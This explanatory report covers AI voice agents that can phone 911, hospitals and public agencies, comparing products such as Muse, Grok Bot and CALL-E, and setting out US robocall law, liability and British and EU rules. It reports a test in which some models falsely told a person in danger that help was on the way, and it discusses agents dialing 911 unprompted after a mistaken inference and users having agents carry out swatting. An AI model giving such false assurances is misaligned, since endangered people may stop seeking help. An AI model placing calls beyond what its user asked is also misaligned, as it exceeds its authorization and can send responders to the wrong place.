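# AI agents that call 911, hospitals and public agencies

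## Emergency lines, public-service lines and the AI agents that can now ring them

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out tasks for a user. It does most of this work in a web browser or the user's accounts, but since the autumn of 2026 several consumer agents in the United States have also been able to make telephone calls. The agent dials a number, speaks in a synthetic voice, listens to the person who answers and reports back to its user. Typical errands are booking a restaurant or asking a cable company a question. A call to a hospital, police station or benefits office works much the same way.

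An emergency line is 911 or a line that a hospital, clinic, poison center, fire service or police force keeps for emergencies. A non-emergency line is an ordinary ten-digit number that a police force or 911 center uses for matters that are not urgent, such as a stolen bicycle. Some public-service lines, such as a hospital's main switchboard or a tax office's help line, have no emergency role.

These products are so new that it is mostly unsettled what agents, their users and their makers owe the people who answer these lines. In *AI Agents Hit The Phones*, Loosemore (2026), writing from Britain, warned people who run services that agents could vastly increase the number of calls they get, and asked whether a citizen might be entitled to have an agent ring on their behalf. Machines such as burglar alarms have been ringing emergency services for decades, and phones that detect a car crash also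 do so. Most of the available evidence comes from these machines, but it applies only partly to agents, because an alarm has one thing to report and cannot answer a question about it.

### From dialing 911 to dispatch

When someone dials 911 on a mobile phone, the three digits mark the call as an emergency, and the carrier has to pick one of several thousand 911 centers to receive it. A call to an ordinary number goes to the same subscriber wherever the caller is. Each 911 center, known in the trade as a public safety answering point (PSAP), answers emergency calls for a city, county or other area. Devices also make exceptions for emergency calls. Google's *Make a call with your voice*, a help page for watches, tells users that they can make an emergency call even with a locked or invalid SIM.

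The carrier picks the center based on the caller's location. For cell phones, older equipment uses the location of the tower that received the call, while newer equipment estimates the location of the phone itself. For landlines, the phone company has a street address on file. Internet calls have other location and routing faults, which matter a good deal for agents whose software runs in a distant data center.

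A call-taker at the center answers and questions the caller, and in small centers also dispatches the responders. The call-taker's screen shows a callback number, which the center can use if the call drops, and some indication of the caller's location. For a mobile phone, this is usually a point on a map with a margin of error. Responders need a dispatchable location, meaning a street address with enough detail, down to the floor or room, to send them to the right place. A point beside a twelve-storey building isn't precise enough.

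The first question is normally about location. Many centers open with some version of "911, what is the address of your emergency?" because a call-taker who has only the address can still send someone. The call-taker next asks for the phone number and what has happened, then works through a triage protocol, a fixed sequence of questions the center uses to decide what help to send and how fast. For the man outside the shop, the early questions are whether he is awake and whether he is breathing.

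The call-taker types the answers into a shared record, and a dispatcher who reads it can send an ambulance while the woman is still talking. In some places the police run the 911 center and transfer medical calls to a fire or ambulance center, which may ask some of the questions again. Someone then stays on the line and coaches her through chest compressions until the crew arrives.

All of this depends heavily on the caller, who is standing next to the man. She can look again when the call-taker asks, put her hands on his chest, and pick up if the center calls back. An AI agent can't do any of these things unless a user or a sensor does them for it.

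### The other numbers

A call to a city's non-emergency line may well reach the same call-taker as a 911 call, though 911 calls get priority. The network routes the call only by the number dialed, so a caller in another state reaches the right office, but the call-taker generally sees a phone number and no location. Companies that monitor burglar alarms rely on these ten-digit lines because an operator in Texas who dialed 911 about a house in Ohio would ordinarily reach a center in Texas.

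A hospital switchboard connects callers to wards and departments. Its operator does not normally send ambulances and will probably tell a caller who describes a heart attack to hang up and dial 911. An agency help line is even less like an emergency line. Callers go through a menu and a queue before a clerk checks their identity and opens a file. An hour on hold is miserable but usually puts nobody in danger.

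Any rule about AI agents has to account for all these numbers. Software that is blocked only from dialing 911 could still call a poison center or the ten-digit line that alarm companies use.

Some emergency lines also use AI to answer calls. When its call-takers are busy, New Orleans uses Carbyne software to screen repeat reports of a known car crash (Knutsson, 2026, *AI may answer some New Orleans 911 calls*). *Reimagining 911* (Peluso, 2026) covers a wider range of AI products meant to reduce call handlers' workload.

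### How a voice agent places a call

A call by an AI agent passes through several layers, and different companies often supply them.

The AI model determines from the user's request whom to ring and what to ask, and generates its words as the conversation goes along. A speech layer connects the model to the call. Some systems transcribe the other person's speech, pass the text to the model and read its reply aloud, while others use a single model that takes in and produces sound. Both kinds have to detect when the other person has finished talking, which is a weak point. Teng Ren, chief executive of the Singapore company AI Rudder, gave an example in a press release, LiveNews.co.nz's *CALL-E Lets AI Agents in ChatGPT, Muse and OpenClaw Make Real Phone Calls* (2026). A restaurant host murmurs "mm-hmm" to agree, and the agent stops mid-sentence as though she had asked something. Then she says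 "Tuesday at" and pauses to check, and the agent cuts in to accept a time she never gave. Ren's company sells a remedy, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but the same fault could also disrupt the exchange of a street address on an emergency call.

Telephony providers such as Twilio, Telnyx and Plivo connect the speech layer to the public telephone network. The developer documentation of xAI, which makes the Grok models, includes examples for all three, according to Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs release notes (2026-06-27)* (2026). The connection uses SIP (session initiation protocol), a common standard for setting up and ending internet phone calls. The documentation also covers keypad tones, which an agent needs to get through phone menus. xAI's *Grok Voice Agent Builder*, a product page for businesses that want their own voice agent, offers a direct connection to any major telephony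 provider and leaves the customer to define the guardrails.

The call also needs a number to display, which can be the user's own, one rented for the agent, or one that many agents share. *Grok Bot*, a setup guide from Bland, which sells phone service for AI agents, shows how little the user has to do to get a number. Grok Bot is a SpaceX agent that works from a cloud computer. The user pastes in a paragraph of instructions and names an area code. Bland texts a six-digit code to the user's phone, and the user passes it on to the agent. The agent then requests payment, which the guide puts at $14.99 for the first month, and the user approves it in a wallet app. The agent now has working credentials and a phone number without the user having opened a signup page.

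On that plan, the agent can call US and Canadian numbers, one call at a time, for up to 60 minutes per call. Those limits would hold back a mass-calling operation, but alone they don't stop an agent from calling a hospital in either country. A user who doesn't want to pay can start on free credits, but the agent then calls from a shared Bland number, and a 911 center that called back might not reach the right person. The choice of number also affects attestation, the telephone company's signed statement of how well it knows the caller and whether the caller may use the number shown.

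Some products also ask for the user's approval before placing a call. *PhoneZero Operator*, a Grok Bot template by a user named Bryan, describes the whole process in one paragraph. The bot guides its owner through setting up accounts at Telnyx and xAI, an identity check, billing, the name the agent will use and a disclaimer that it is an AI. It must then plan the call, wait for an explicit yes, place one call and report what a live person said. Whoever uses the bot is responsible for complying with the law and the vendors' terms.

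Several layers could block an AI agent's call to an emergency number. The model could refuse to place it, the calling software could check the number against a list, or the telephony provider could decline to connect it. A company can also simply ban these calls in its terms and rely on users to comply.

### What the current products do

Meta opened calling to paying US subscribers of its AI agent Muse on November 12, 2026 (Bell, 2026, *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf*). A limited test had begun in September, which Koebler (2026) describes in *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans*. *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month* (Keverenge, 2026) is the fullest comparison of the rival products. Two more articles cover Grok's calling feature. *Grok Bot Can Now Make Phone Calls for You* (Hembree, 2026) goes through the company's terms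 of October 31, and EconoTimes' *Grok Adds Approval-Based Calling for Verified U.S. Users* describes the version available by December 4.

| Product | Whom it calls | What the user controls | Where it stops | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse (Meta) | US businesses | Gets a transcript and summary afterwards | Paid plans only, from $20 a month | Keverenge; Koebler |
| Call for Me (Google) | Businesses, from the user's own number | Live transcript; can take over the call | Eligible Pixel phones in the US | Keverenge |
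| Grok Bot | US businesses and consenting individuals, now from the user's verified number | Approves each call; live transcript; can join or hang up | Terms prohibit emergency services, marketing and impersonation | EconoTimes; Hembree |
| Concierge (Instinct, a startup) | No details given | No details given | No details given | Keverenge |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Depends on a third-party connector such as AgentPhone | Depends on the connector | No built-in consumer calling feature | Keverenge |
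| CALL-E (AI Rudder) | Whomever the user's own agent asks it to ring | Approves the exact plan of each call | A check stops calls that pose as the FBI or 911 | LiveNews.co.nz |

These agents can hold a long and fairly awkward conversation. Hembree relates how the technology creator Peter Yang had Grok Bot negotiate a Comcast internet bill. Yang says the bot spent about 25 minutes on the phone, turned down three attempts to sell extra services, used a competitor's offer as leverage and paused for his approval before accepting the final terms. He put the saving at nearly $500 a year. This is one user's account of a successful call, and mistakes on a billing call do relatively little harm. But an agent that can handle such a call could certainly get through a hospital's phone menu.

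EconoTimes already lists a health care use, calling a dental office to ask which insurance it accepts. Muse's category of "US businesses" is vague, since many American hospitals are private companies while others belong to a county. A police station is not a business, even if a directory of local numbers lists it like one.

### Published rules on emergency calls

Grok Bot has the clearest rule of the products in the table. According to Hembree, its terms prohibit calls to emergency services. They also make the customer the "caller of record", responsible for the bot's calls and their consequences, including those the customer neither intended nor anticipated. Calls must open with a statement that a virtual assistant is speaking on someone's behalf, and the user cannot switch this statement off. This is a form of disclosure, which means telling the person who answers that the caller is a machine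 and whom it represents.

Hembree's account does not define an emergency service. 911 surely counts, a poison center probably does, and a police non-emergency line might or might not. It is also unclear whether any software enforces the ban. If none does, and the bot dials 911 for an unconscious user, the terms would seem to make that user responsible for a call they knew nothing about.

CALL-E's check addresses a different danger by stopping an agent from pretending to be 911. AI Rudder's release does not describe any bar on calling 911. Keverenge's comparison doesn't mention emergency numbers for any product, though each company's own terms may cover them.

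Google's *Make calls with the Gemini mobile app on Android* describes a simpler feature, in which Gemini, Google's AI assistant, dials a number through the phone's calling app. The page tells users not to call emergency services this way and to use the calling app directly. Its sample requests, however, include asking Gemini to call the nearest hospital. The two pieces of advice are consistent if "emergency services" is read narrowly, but a frightened person with chest pain may not read it that way, and the sample request would take that person to a switchboard. Google's watch page, by contrast, describes a spoken command that sends a text message to 911.

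In the Gemini feature, the user speaks once the call connects, so the warning is about dialing. The warning is therefore weak evidence of how Google treats Call for Me, where Gemini speaks.

Cloud software can place 911 calls. Google Cloud's *Emergency and special services calling* describes a function for human staff in customer-service call centers in the US and Canada. If an administrator sets it up, a staff member can dial 911, bring the customer into the call, take a callback if the line drops, and leave once the customer and the call-taker are talking to each other. US lines also have a test number, 933. Makers of consumer agents could in principle build the same features, but the call-center version has a trained person operating it and an employer who chose to turn it on.

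Users also need to know whether their assistant can call anyone. The Stochastic Parrot's *The Emergency Protocol* (2026) tested 23 AI models on three emergencies, three times each. Nineteen models said in every answer that they could not call anyone. In all three tries, Llama 4 Maverick told a person who was in danger and could not speak that it was alerting the authorities, while Nova 2 Lite said that help was on the way. The test provides limited evidence because it was automated, another AI model judged the answers, and the models had no telephone. Still, the false answers are dangerous because a person who believes that help is coming may stop looking for it. Accurate answers are harder to give when an assistant can make some calls. An assistant that booked a table by phone the day before can't truthfully say "I can't call anyone", and would have to explain which numbers it can and can't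 call.

### Four kinds of automated contact

Automated calls to emergency and public-service lines come in four kinds, distinguished by who decided to make the call and who chose the words.

A device alert is an automatic call or message triggered by a sensor, such as one in a burglar alarm or a phone that detects a crash. Engineers set the threshold and the message in advance, so nobody decides anything at the time. Some alerts pass through an intermediary like RapidSOS (2022), whose terms of use cover an emergency response platform for app makers, home security firms, vehicle companies and 911 centers. Many household devices with sensors don't send such alerts. Wyze's terms, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *No Life Safety or Emergency Use of Products*, state that its products are not a monitored emergency system and that the company will never dispatch help. ConductAtlas rates the provision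 as common, counting it at 238 of 343 platforms.

When software relays or voices a human call, a person decides whether to call and what to say. For example, someone who cannot speak types a sentence and a synthetic voice reads it out. The call-taker hears a machine, but every answer comes from a person, who is often at the scene.

A delegated call is one that an AI agent places because its user told it to make that call, leaving the agent to choose the words. Nearly everything in the product table is of this kind. Some misuse is too, such as when a user has an agent carry out swatting, which is making a false emergency report to send armed police to someone's address.

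An unprompted call is one that an agent decides to make without its user's instruction. For example, an agent might read a suicidal message in its user's inbox and call 911. No product in the table advertises unprompted calling.

Mixing these up leads to bad inferences. Figures on false burglar alarms describe sensors with fixed thresholds, so they are weak evidence about an agent that misreads an email. A good argument for letting a deaf person speak to 911 through software does not support letting an agent call 911 on its own judgment.

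Some calls are partly delegated and partly unprompted. Suppose a woman with epilepsy who lives alone tells her agent, "Message me every evening at nine, and call for help if I stop answering." One evening she doesn't reply. She asked for a call, but she never said how long a silence counts or whom to call. The agent has to decide whether she is having a seizure or has fallen asleep early, and whether "help" means her sister, the police non-emergency line or 911. Because the agent makes those decisions itself, a 911 call would be unprompted in most of the ways that matter. If she had said "if I miss three messages in fifteen minutes, ring my sister on this number", the agent would have nothing left to judge. That call would be delegated, with a trigger that works much like a sensor.

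Her instruction also conflicts with the approval step. CALL-E places a call only after the user approves that exact plan, and Grok asks for approval before every call. A woman in the middle of a seizure can't tap a button, so a safeguard that makes sense for dinner bookings would block the one call she set the agent up to make. Muse may be more flexible. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, a separate system named Sentinel allows each action, blocks it or sends it to the user for approval, and lower-risk tasks can go ahead on permission the user gave earlier. Meta's executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small thing start approving by reflex. The article dates from Muse's launch and doesn't discuss phone calls, so it's unclear whether a call to a sister would count as lower-risk, though a call to 911 almost certainly wouldn't.

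Koebler found that in Meta's September test, Muse could hand a request to a trained person in a call center, who then placed the call. One employee reported that a tester learned only afterwards that a human had made it. This is a delegated call by origin, because the user gave the errand to Muse, but announcing that a virtual assistant is calling would be false because the speaker is a person. Having a human caller makes less difference to the call-taker than it seems. The contractor can understand an unexpected question and admit to not knowing the answer, which helps, but is no closer to the patient than the software is and has only the user's written request to work from.

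An agent making one kind of call may also have to decide whether to make another. Suppose a man asks his agent to book a doctor's appointment and mentions a tight chest. When the agent relays the symptom, the receptionist says he should dial 911 at once. If the agent dials 911 itself, the call is unprompted even though a medical office urged it, because the man asked only for an appointment. The agent could instead pass the message to the man immediately. If he is awake, he can make the call himself from a phone that gives the 911 center a location and a callback number.

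## When the law lets a machine call an emergency line, and who answers for a wrong call

US law has restricted machine calls to emergency lines since 1991, when Congress passed the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA), mostly to curb automated telemarketing. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone service, carries out the Act through 47 CFR 64.1200. eCFR's *Delivery restrictions*, the government's online text of the rule as of July 20, 2026, bars anyone from initiating a call to an emergency line with an autodialer or "an artificial or prerecorded voice", unless the call has an emergency purpose or the called party has agreed to it beforehand.

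An AI agent may call 911 to report a heart attack, but not to ask what time the fireworks start. The difficulty is mostly with calls that turn out to be wrong. Congress and the FCC had in mind machines that played recordings to thousands of people, so parts of the rule fit poorly when software calls one number and holds a conversation.

### What counts as an artificial voice

The rule defines an autodialer as equipment that can store or produce telephone numbers with a random or sequential number generator and then dial them. In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), the Supreme Court read that definition narrowly, so equipment that only dials chosen numbers falls outside it. An AI agent that looks up a hospital's number and calls it is very probably not an autodialer. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) describes a robocall as a call that an autodialer places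 and that also carries a prerecorded or artificial voice, which would exclude most AI agents' calls. But the rule covers calls with either feature, so an agent's artificial voice is enough for the rule to apply.

On February 8, 2024, the FCC settled most of the doubt about AI voices by ruling unanimously that a voice generated by current AI technology is "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. Weeks earlier, thousands of people in New Hampshire had received calls in which a cloned voice of President Biden discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. The FCC also declined to make an exception for systems sold as the equivalent of a live agent, so an AI agent's voice counts as artificial however well it converses.

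That ruling is less secure than it was. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal trial courts need not follow the FCC's readings of the Act. A maker could now argue that Congress meant the Act to cover only one-way announcements, and that the rule's paragraph on identifying the caller refers to voice "messages". The argument looks weak, because the Act lists artificial voices separately from prerecorded ones, and synthetic speech is artificial in the ordinary sense of the word. The FCC could also relax its own rules. In October 2026 it was considering a conservative group's request to do so for political calls, including those that use AI voices, according to Scripps News' *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026). A change confined to political calls would not affect the rules for calls to emergency lines.

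Because the test concerns the voice, it produces some odd results. When Meta's Muse hands an errand to a contractor in a call center, a person speaks, so this part of the rule doesn't apply, although the errand is the same. A woman who can't speak and types her words into a speech program is also using an artificial voice, so she can call 911 in an emergency only because of the emergency exception. In August 2024 the FCC proposed a wider exemption for people with speech and hearing disabilities, along with duties to disclose AI calls.

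### Who "initiates" the call

The rule applies to whoever "initiates" the call, a term the FCC has explained only in decisions about other products. In a 2013 ruling on the satellite company Dish Network, it held that a person initiates a call by taking the steps necessary to physically place it, and that a minor role in causing the call is generally not enough. In 2015 it added that someone can be so involved in placing a particular call that the law treats them as having initiated it.

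In the 2015 decision, the FCC treated users of the app TextMe as the initiators of its text-message invitations, because they had to tap a button to invite friends, pick the friends and tap again to send. Another app, Glide, sent invitations to a user's contacts automatically unless the user stopped it, so the FCC held the app's maker responsible.

A delegated call resembles TextMe if the user sees the number, approves the plan and presses a button. An unprompted call resembles Glide, since the maker's software chose the recipient and the moment. A less clear case is a user who says "find out whether I should worry about this rash" and whose agent picks a clinic's emergency line. The 2015 reasoning could support either comparison, because the user wanted a call of some kind but the agent chose the one number that the law protects.

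The telephony provider usually carries other people's calls, but the FCC listed as a relevant factor whether a company offering a calling platform had knowingly let its clients use it unlawfully. Telephone companies have a separate duty to know their customers, and Carr (2026) complained in *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* that some are not doing this well enough.

The "caller of record" clause in Grok Bot's terms binds only the customer and the company. It can't determine who initiated a call under federal law, and a 911 center never agreed to it.

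Artificial-voice messages must begin by naming the person or business responsible for initiating the call, and must give a telephone number during or after the message. Neither requirement has an exception for emergencies. An agent calling about a man who has stopped breathing would therefore have to start by naming the responsible party, even though lawyers might disagree about who that is.

### Which lines the rule protects

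The rule covers "any emergency telephone line", including 911 and the emergency lines of hospitals, doctors' offices, other health care facilities, poison centers, fire services and police forces. The rule introduces these examples with "including", so the list isn't complete. The 988 suicide and crisis line, which opened in 2022, is not on it but would be a natural addition.

The FCC has not defined "emergency line" in this rule, and the non-emergency numbers of police forces and 911 centers are the hardest to classify. They look like ordinary office numbers but can receive urgent calls. In a related 2012 rule, the FCC let 911 centers protect administrative lines that sometimes take overflow emergency calls. That supports reading the term broadly but doesn't settle the question, because the 2012 rule is worded differently. Hospital switchboards and agency help lines mostly fall outside this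 provision.

Two neighboring provisions set the same condition, consent or an emergency, for artificial-voice calls to mobile phones and to patients' rooms in hospitals or residents' rooms in homes for the elderly. The woman with epilepsy who wants her agent to call her sister should therefore get the sister's consent first. The emergency exception should cover a call to the sister's mobile because of a real seizure, but if the woman has only fallen asleep, the call is lawful because of the sister's earlier consent.

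Consent could also work for 911 centers. A center might agree in advance to take calls from one company's agents, perhaps after testing them. But the company would need agreement from every center, or from some body entitled to speak for them.

### What makes an emergency purpose

The rule defines emergency purposes as "calls made necessary in any situation affecting the health and safety ...". A heart attack qualifies, and a smell of gas should too. The rule on the 911 registry has nearly the same definition but says "any person" instead of consumers, which would more clearly cover a stranger lying on the pavement. A judge would probably interpret the two definitions the same way.

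The words "made necessary" are harder to interpret. Suppose a user with a working phone asks his agent to dial 911 because he dislikes talking to strangers. The emergency made a call necessary, but arguably didn't require a machine to make it. The sensible reading is that the emergency only has to justify contacting the line, whoever or whatever places the call. Otherwise a call-taker's lawyer could dispute whether a frightened man should have made the call himself.

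A harder question is whether the emergency must be real or whether a reasonable belief in one is enough. The definition refers to the situation, not the caller's belief about it. Under a literal reading, a call about a sleeping woman was not necessary, however carefully the agent reasoned. But people call 911 about things that turn out not to be emergencies, and call-takers want them to. A reading that penalized every mistaken machine call would discourage makers from building emergency calling at all, including for people who can't use a phone.

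Existing decisions concern automated calls to consumers, not to emergency lines. In March 2020 the FCC accepted calls about COVID-19 as emergency calls if they came from hospitals or public officials, were purely informational and concerned an imminent risk. Some federal courts have also accepted pharmacies' automated prescription reminders as emergency calls. In *Coleman v. Rite Aid of Georgia* (2018), however, a court let a claim proceed over reminders that kept reaching the wrong man after he had asked the pharmacy to stop. *Coleman* carries over reasonably well to AI agents, because it suggests that a caller who has learned of an error can't keep treating its calls as emergency calls. It is much less useful for judging a first mistaken call to 911.

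Telephone companies can't easily sort this out while the phone is ringing. The FCC's blocking rules let them stop many kinds of suspect calls, but don't let them block "an emergency call placed to 911". A company has only a number and a connection request to go on, and would have to let the doubtful call through and leave the question for afterwards.

### The September 2026 order

The FCC changed its robocall rules this autumn, but the changes hardly matter to AI callers. The commissioners received the draft, the FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), on September 9 for their September 30 meeting. They adopted an order, which the agency released on October 1. The law firm Wiley gives November 25 as the effective date in its client alert *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes*.

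The order deals mainly with how people withdraw consent to automated calls. Telling a bank to stop sending payment reminders no longer stops its fraud alerts too, unless the customer wants that. Callers can name a single method of opting out, such as a website, if they disclose it clearly. Banks also get more freedom to send fraud alerts. The draft's amendments do not change the ban on artificial-voice calls to emergency lines or the definition of emergency purposes.

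The provisions on withdrawing consent may have a side effect, because they apply to all the calls restricted by the rule's opening paragraph, including calls to emergency lines. If a 911 center had agreed to take a company's automated calls and then changed its mind, the company could apparently insist that the center use the designated website or telephone number, and would then have up to ten business days to comply. The drafters were thinking of bank customers, and ten days of unwanted calls is much more serious for an emergency line. A center that agrees to such calls should include a faster way to withdraw consent in the agreement.

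In the accompanying further notice, the FCC asks whether to shorten that ten-day limit. It also asks about text replies, a single opt-out for everything, and the treatment of affiliated companies. Comments closed on November 25, and replies are due by December 28. The draft notice contains no question about AI callers to emergency lines. The order also tells FCC staff to rewrite the robocall rules in plainer language, but they may not change the substance, so they can't use the rewrite to decide what an AI agent may do.

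### The 911 do-not-call registry

Congress tried to give 911 centers stronger protection in a 2012 tax act, which ordered the FCC to create a registry of the centers' telephone numbers and forbid autodialed calls to them. The FCC explained in the Federal Register (2012) that autodialers can tie up public safety lines and keep the public from getting through.

Under the plan, a center would register its numbers. Anyone operating an autodialer would have to download the list of registered numbers, refresh it at least every 31 days and avoid calling the numbers on it. The fine for a prohibited call would be between $10,000 and $100,000, depending partly on whether the operator had been negligent, reckless or willful. The fine for leaking the list would be between $100,000 and $1 million. Firms that the FCC doesn't ordinarily regulate would get a formal warning first, but after a second violation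 the FCC could usually fine them for both.

The FCC made an exception for emergencies, although the 2012 act did not spell one out. Companies and public bodies had described automated systems that route calls to the right 911 center, for example to give the location of a car crash, and no commenter opposed letting those calls through. The exception is a useful precedent because the FCC accepted that some machine calls help 911 centers. But the services it had in mind called after a person or system had verified the need for help, which an AI agent acting on an ambiguous text message may not have done.

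The rules were to take effect at least six months after the FCC announced that the registry was operating. Nine years later, the registry still had not opened. The FCC's *Enhancing Security of Public Safety Answering Point Communications* (2021) describes the agency's concern that a central list of 911 centers' numbers would help anyone planning to flood the centers with calls. The agency proposed giving the list only to telephone companies, which would block calls from registered autodialer numbers to registered 911 numbers. But an attacker might still register somebody else's number as an autodialer and so prevent that person from reaching help.

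As of July 2026 the registry rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations, and its amendment history listed only 2012, so the 2021 blocking proposal had not changed it. In January, FCC (2026) proposed repealing about 21 obsolete public-safety provisions. The registry rule was not among them, but the proposal covered other parts of the code, so the omission is only weak evidence of any plan to revive the registry. The published rules therefore contain a ban, backed by large fines, that relies on a list which, as far as those rules show, has never come into use.

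Even a working registry would miss most consumer AI agents. Its ban applies to operators of autodialers, and after *Duguid* an agent that picks out one number doesn't appear to be one. In 2021 the FCC asked whether the decision had narrowed the registry's protection. Blocking by number would also be dangerous. Grok Bot and Google's Call for Me now call from the user's own number, so a block meant for the agent could stop the user from personally calling a registered 911 line.

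### Alarms that dial with a recording

States and cities had already faced a simpler version of this problem with burglar alarms. Many local ordinances forbid an "automatic voice dialer", typically a device that telephones the police when triggered and plays a prerecorded request for help. New York's General Business Law more broadly bars automatic dialing-announcing devices from calling 911 or the emergency lines of fire, ambulance and police services.

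A call-taker can't find out from a recording whether the homeowner has already turned the alarm off, and the recording may keep playing while she tries to end the call. An AI agent can answer her questions, so that reason for the ban applies less strongly. The other reason, that a sensor can trip with no burglar present, also applies to any agent that acts on weak signs. A law that bans "prerecorded" messages probably doesn't cover speech that a model composes during the call, even where lawmakers would have wanted to include it. Makers have to check the wording of state and local laws place by place, and an agent can call the police in a city its user has never visited.

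### False reports and what the caller knew

Criminal liability, by contrast, usually depends on what the caller knew or intended. California punishes a person who reports an emergency, or causes someone to report one, knowing the report is false. Texas requires that the person know the report is "false or baseless". A federal hoax statute covers false information about certain serious crimes, such as bombings, and requires intent to convey false or misleading information. The penalties rise steeply if someone is hurt or killed.

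Swatting by AI agent is therefore legally fairly straightforward. If a man tells his agent to report a shooting at his rival's house, he knows there has been no shooting. California's wording about causing a report fits his conduct well, and criminal law generally treats a person who acts through an unknowing go-between as if he had acted himself. Investigators may still struggle to find him or prove what he typed.

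A prosecutor cannot charge an AI agent, and the harder cases are those in which no person knew the report was false. The agent's maker knows that language models sometimes produce untrue statements, but that is different from knowing that a particular report was false. The case for liability would be stronger if engineers learned that a specific fault was sending invented reports to 911 and did not stop it, though a prosecutor would still need a statute whose mental element could be met by a company's inaction.

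### Claims for money

The TCPA lets the recipient of an unlawful robocall sue for actual losses or $500 a call, whichever is more. A court can triple the award if the violation was willful or knowing. The basic $500 doesn't depend on fault, which makes this the simplest claim against a careless maker. That amount would cover little of a lawyer's fee for one wrong call, but if the same error produced ten thousand calls, the total could reach $5 million. The FCC can also impose penalties, including up to $10,000 extra for each intentional violation, and state attorneys general can sue.

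These remedies protect the line that received the call. A homeowner whose door the police broke down, or a patient whose ambulance went to the wrong house, would ordinarily have to sue for negligence and show that the maker owed them reasonable care, failed to take it, and so caused the harm.

A plaintiff could prove without much difficulty that a company foresaw emergency calls if its terms mention emergency services. If Grok Bot's terms forbid such calls and no software stops it from dialing 911, a plaintiff's lawyer will ask why the company didn't block the number. The company could answer that a block would also stop calls that save lives. Causation would be harder to prove, because the patient's family would have to show that the diverted ambulance would have arrived in time to make a difference, and doctors often can't be confident either way.

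The county that runs the 911 center may also have trouble recovering its costs. Many American courts hold that a public body can't recover the ordinary cost of an emergency response from the person whose negligence caused it unless a statute allows it. In *City of Flagstaff v. Atchison, Topeka and Santa Fe Railway* (1983), a federal appeals court refused to make a railroad pay a city for the cost of an evacuation. California's false-report law makes offenders liable for the cost of the response, but only if they knew the report was false. Local false-alarm fees typically apply to registered alarms. The public may well bear the expense of an innocent but useless call by an AI agent.

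A maker can also create a duty by offering help. Under long-standing American negligence law, someone who undertakes to protect another person may be liable if they do it carelessly and that person relies on them. An assistant that falsely tells a user an ambulance is coming closely fits that description.

Courts are still deciding whether software counts as a product, which would open the way to product liability claims. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge allowed such claims over a companion chatbot to go forward. Legislators have begun to write liability into statutes. *CALIFORNIA OPENS THE COURTHOUSE DOOR* (Gonzalez, 2026) describes a new right to sue AI chatbot operators for actual damages and attorneys' fees. That law is part of a package to protect children from social media and companion chatbots, so it is not aimed at an adult's telephone agent.

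Some companies that carry 911 calls have statutory protection from lawsuits. Federal law gives mobile and internet telephone companies at least as much protection as a state gives its local telephone company. Other providers of emergency communications can qualify if the FCC requires their service, or if the local or state 911 authority has specifically authorized it. A general-purpose AI agent with no such authorization would not qualify. A maker that obtained authorization might be safer in court than one that let its agent call 911 without it.

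The contract between user and company settles part of the question of who pays for a wrong call. Its terms may cap what the company pays, send disputes to arbitration or require the user to cover the company's losses. A court may refuse to enforce a term it finds grossly unfair, especially if the user neither asked for nor knew about the call. The terms generally don't bind people who never agreed to them, such as a neighbor whose ambulance was late because of the call.

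### Three calls to 911

Suppose a man feels crushing pain in his chest and tells his agent to dial 911. The agent gives his address, repeats what he said and answers the call-taker's questions from what he tells it. The voice is artificial and the line is protected, but the robocall rule allows the call because it is for an emergency. No one has made a false report. If he used Grok Bot, he would have broken its terms, even in an emergency. The maker's legal risk comes mainly from the agent handling the call badly, for instance if it gives an old address from his account and the crew goes there.

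In the earlier example, the woman with epilepsy has an agent that dials 911 after she leaves three messages unanswered, and it reports exactly that. She is asleep with her phone on silent, and the police force her door. No one has committed a crime, because no one knowingly reported anything false. The robocall rule doesn't make clear whether the call was lawful. If an emergency purpose requires a real emergency, the call was unlawful. If a reasonable belief is enough, a court has to decide whose belief counts, since the woman was asleep and the company's staff had never heard of her. The call's initiator may also be the woman, because she set up the trigger, or the agent's maker, because it chose to have the agent call 911 rather than her sister.

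Her own instruction weakens her claim for the broken door. The agent's accurate report weakens it too, because the call-taker knew how thin the evidence was and could decide what to send. If the agent had reported three missed messages as "she is having a seizure," the damage would be the same, but its maker would be in a much worse position.

A different man asks his agent to renew a prescription. The model confuses the number of tablets in the bottle with the number he has taken, concludes that he has overdosed and dials 911 without asking him. Because there was no emergency, the call seems to break the robocall rule unless a court accepts the software's mistaken conclusion as a kind of belief. It would be strange for a defect in the product to excuse the call. Under the reasoning in *Glide*, the maker initiated the call, but it may try to use its terms to put the consequences on the man.

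The false-report offenses again apply to nobody. Tripled damages would also be difficult to win. In its 2012 registry order, the FCC relied on a definition of "willful" that covers a conscious and deliberate act, whether or not the actor meant to break the law. The company deliberately released the agent, but no person deliberately placed this call. That defense would weaken if it happened a hundred times and the company had the complaints on file. After one call, the 911 center has a claim for perhaps $500, and the man has been frightened by a visit from paramedics.

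### Britain and the European Union

British law has no close equivalent to the American rule. The main restriction on automated calls, in the Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations 2003, concerns direct marketing, so an AI agent that dialed 999, the British emergency number, by mistake would not break it. The communications regulator, Ofcom, can act against persistent misuse of a network and fine the person responsible up to £2 million, but a single wrong call is not persistent misuse.

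False-report offenses in Britain are similar to the American ones. The Criminal Law Act 1967 covers people who waste police time by knowingly making a false report, and the Fire and Rescue Services Act 2004 covers those who knowingly give a false alarm of fire or cause someone else to give one. The honest mistake about the sleeping woman would therefore be a clearer case in Britain than in the United States, because it would be neither a crime nor grounds for a robocall claim. Anyone who suffered a loss would still have to prove negligence.

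The European Union requires certain machines to call emergency services. Under a 2015 regulation, new types of passenger car and light van approved since March 31, 2018 must have eCall, a system that dials 112, the European emergency number, after a serious crash. It sends the vehicle's position and opens a voice line between the emergency center and the people inside. Lawmakers could require this because engineers can test a crash sensor and a fixed data message before the vehicle goes on sale. An AI agent that decides for itself when to call and writes its own report has no fixed trigger or message to test.

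## Whether an AI agent should call for help without being asked

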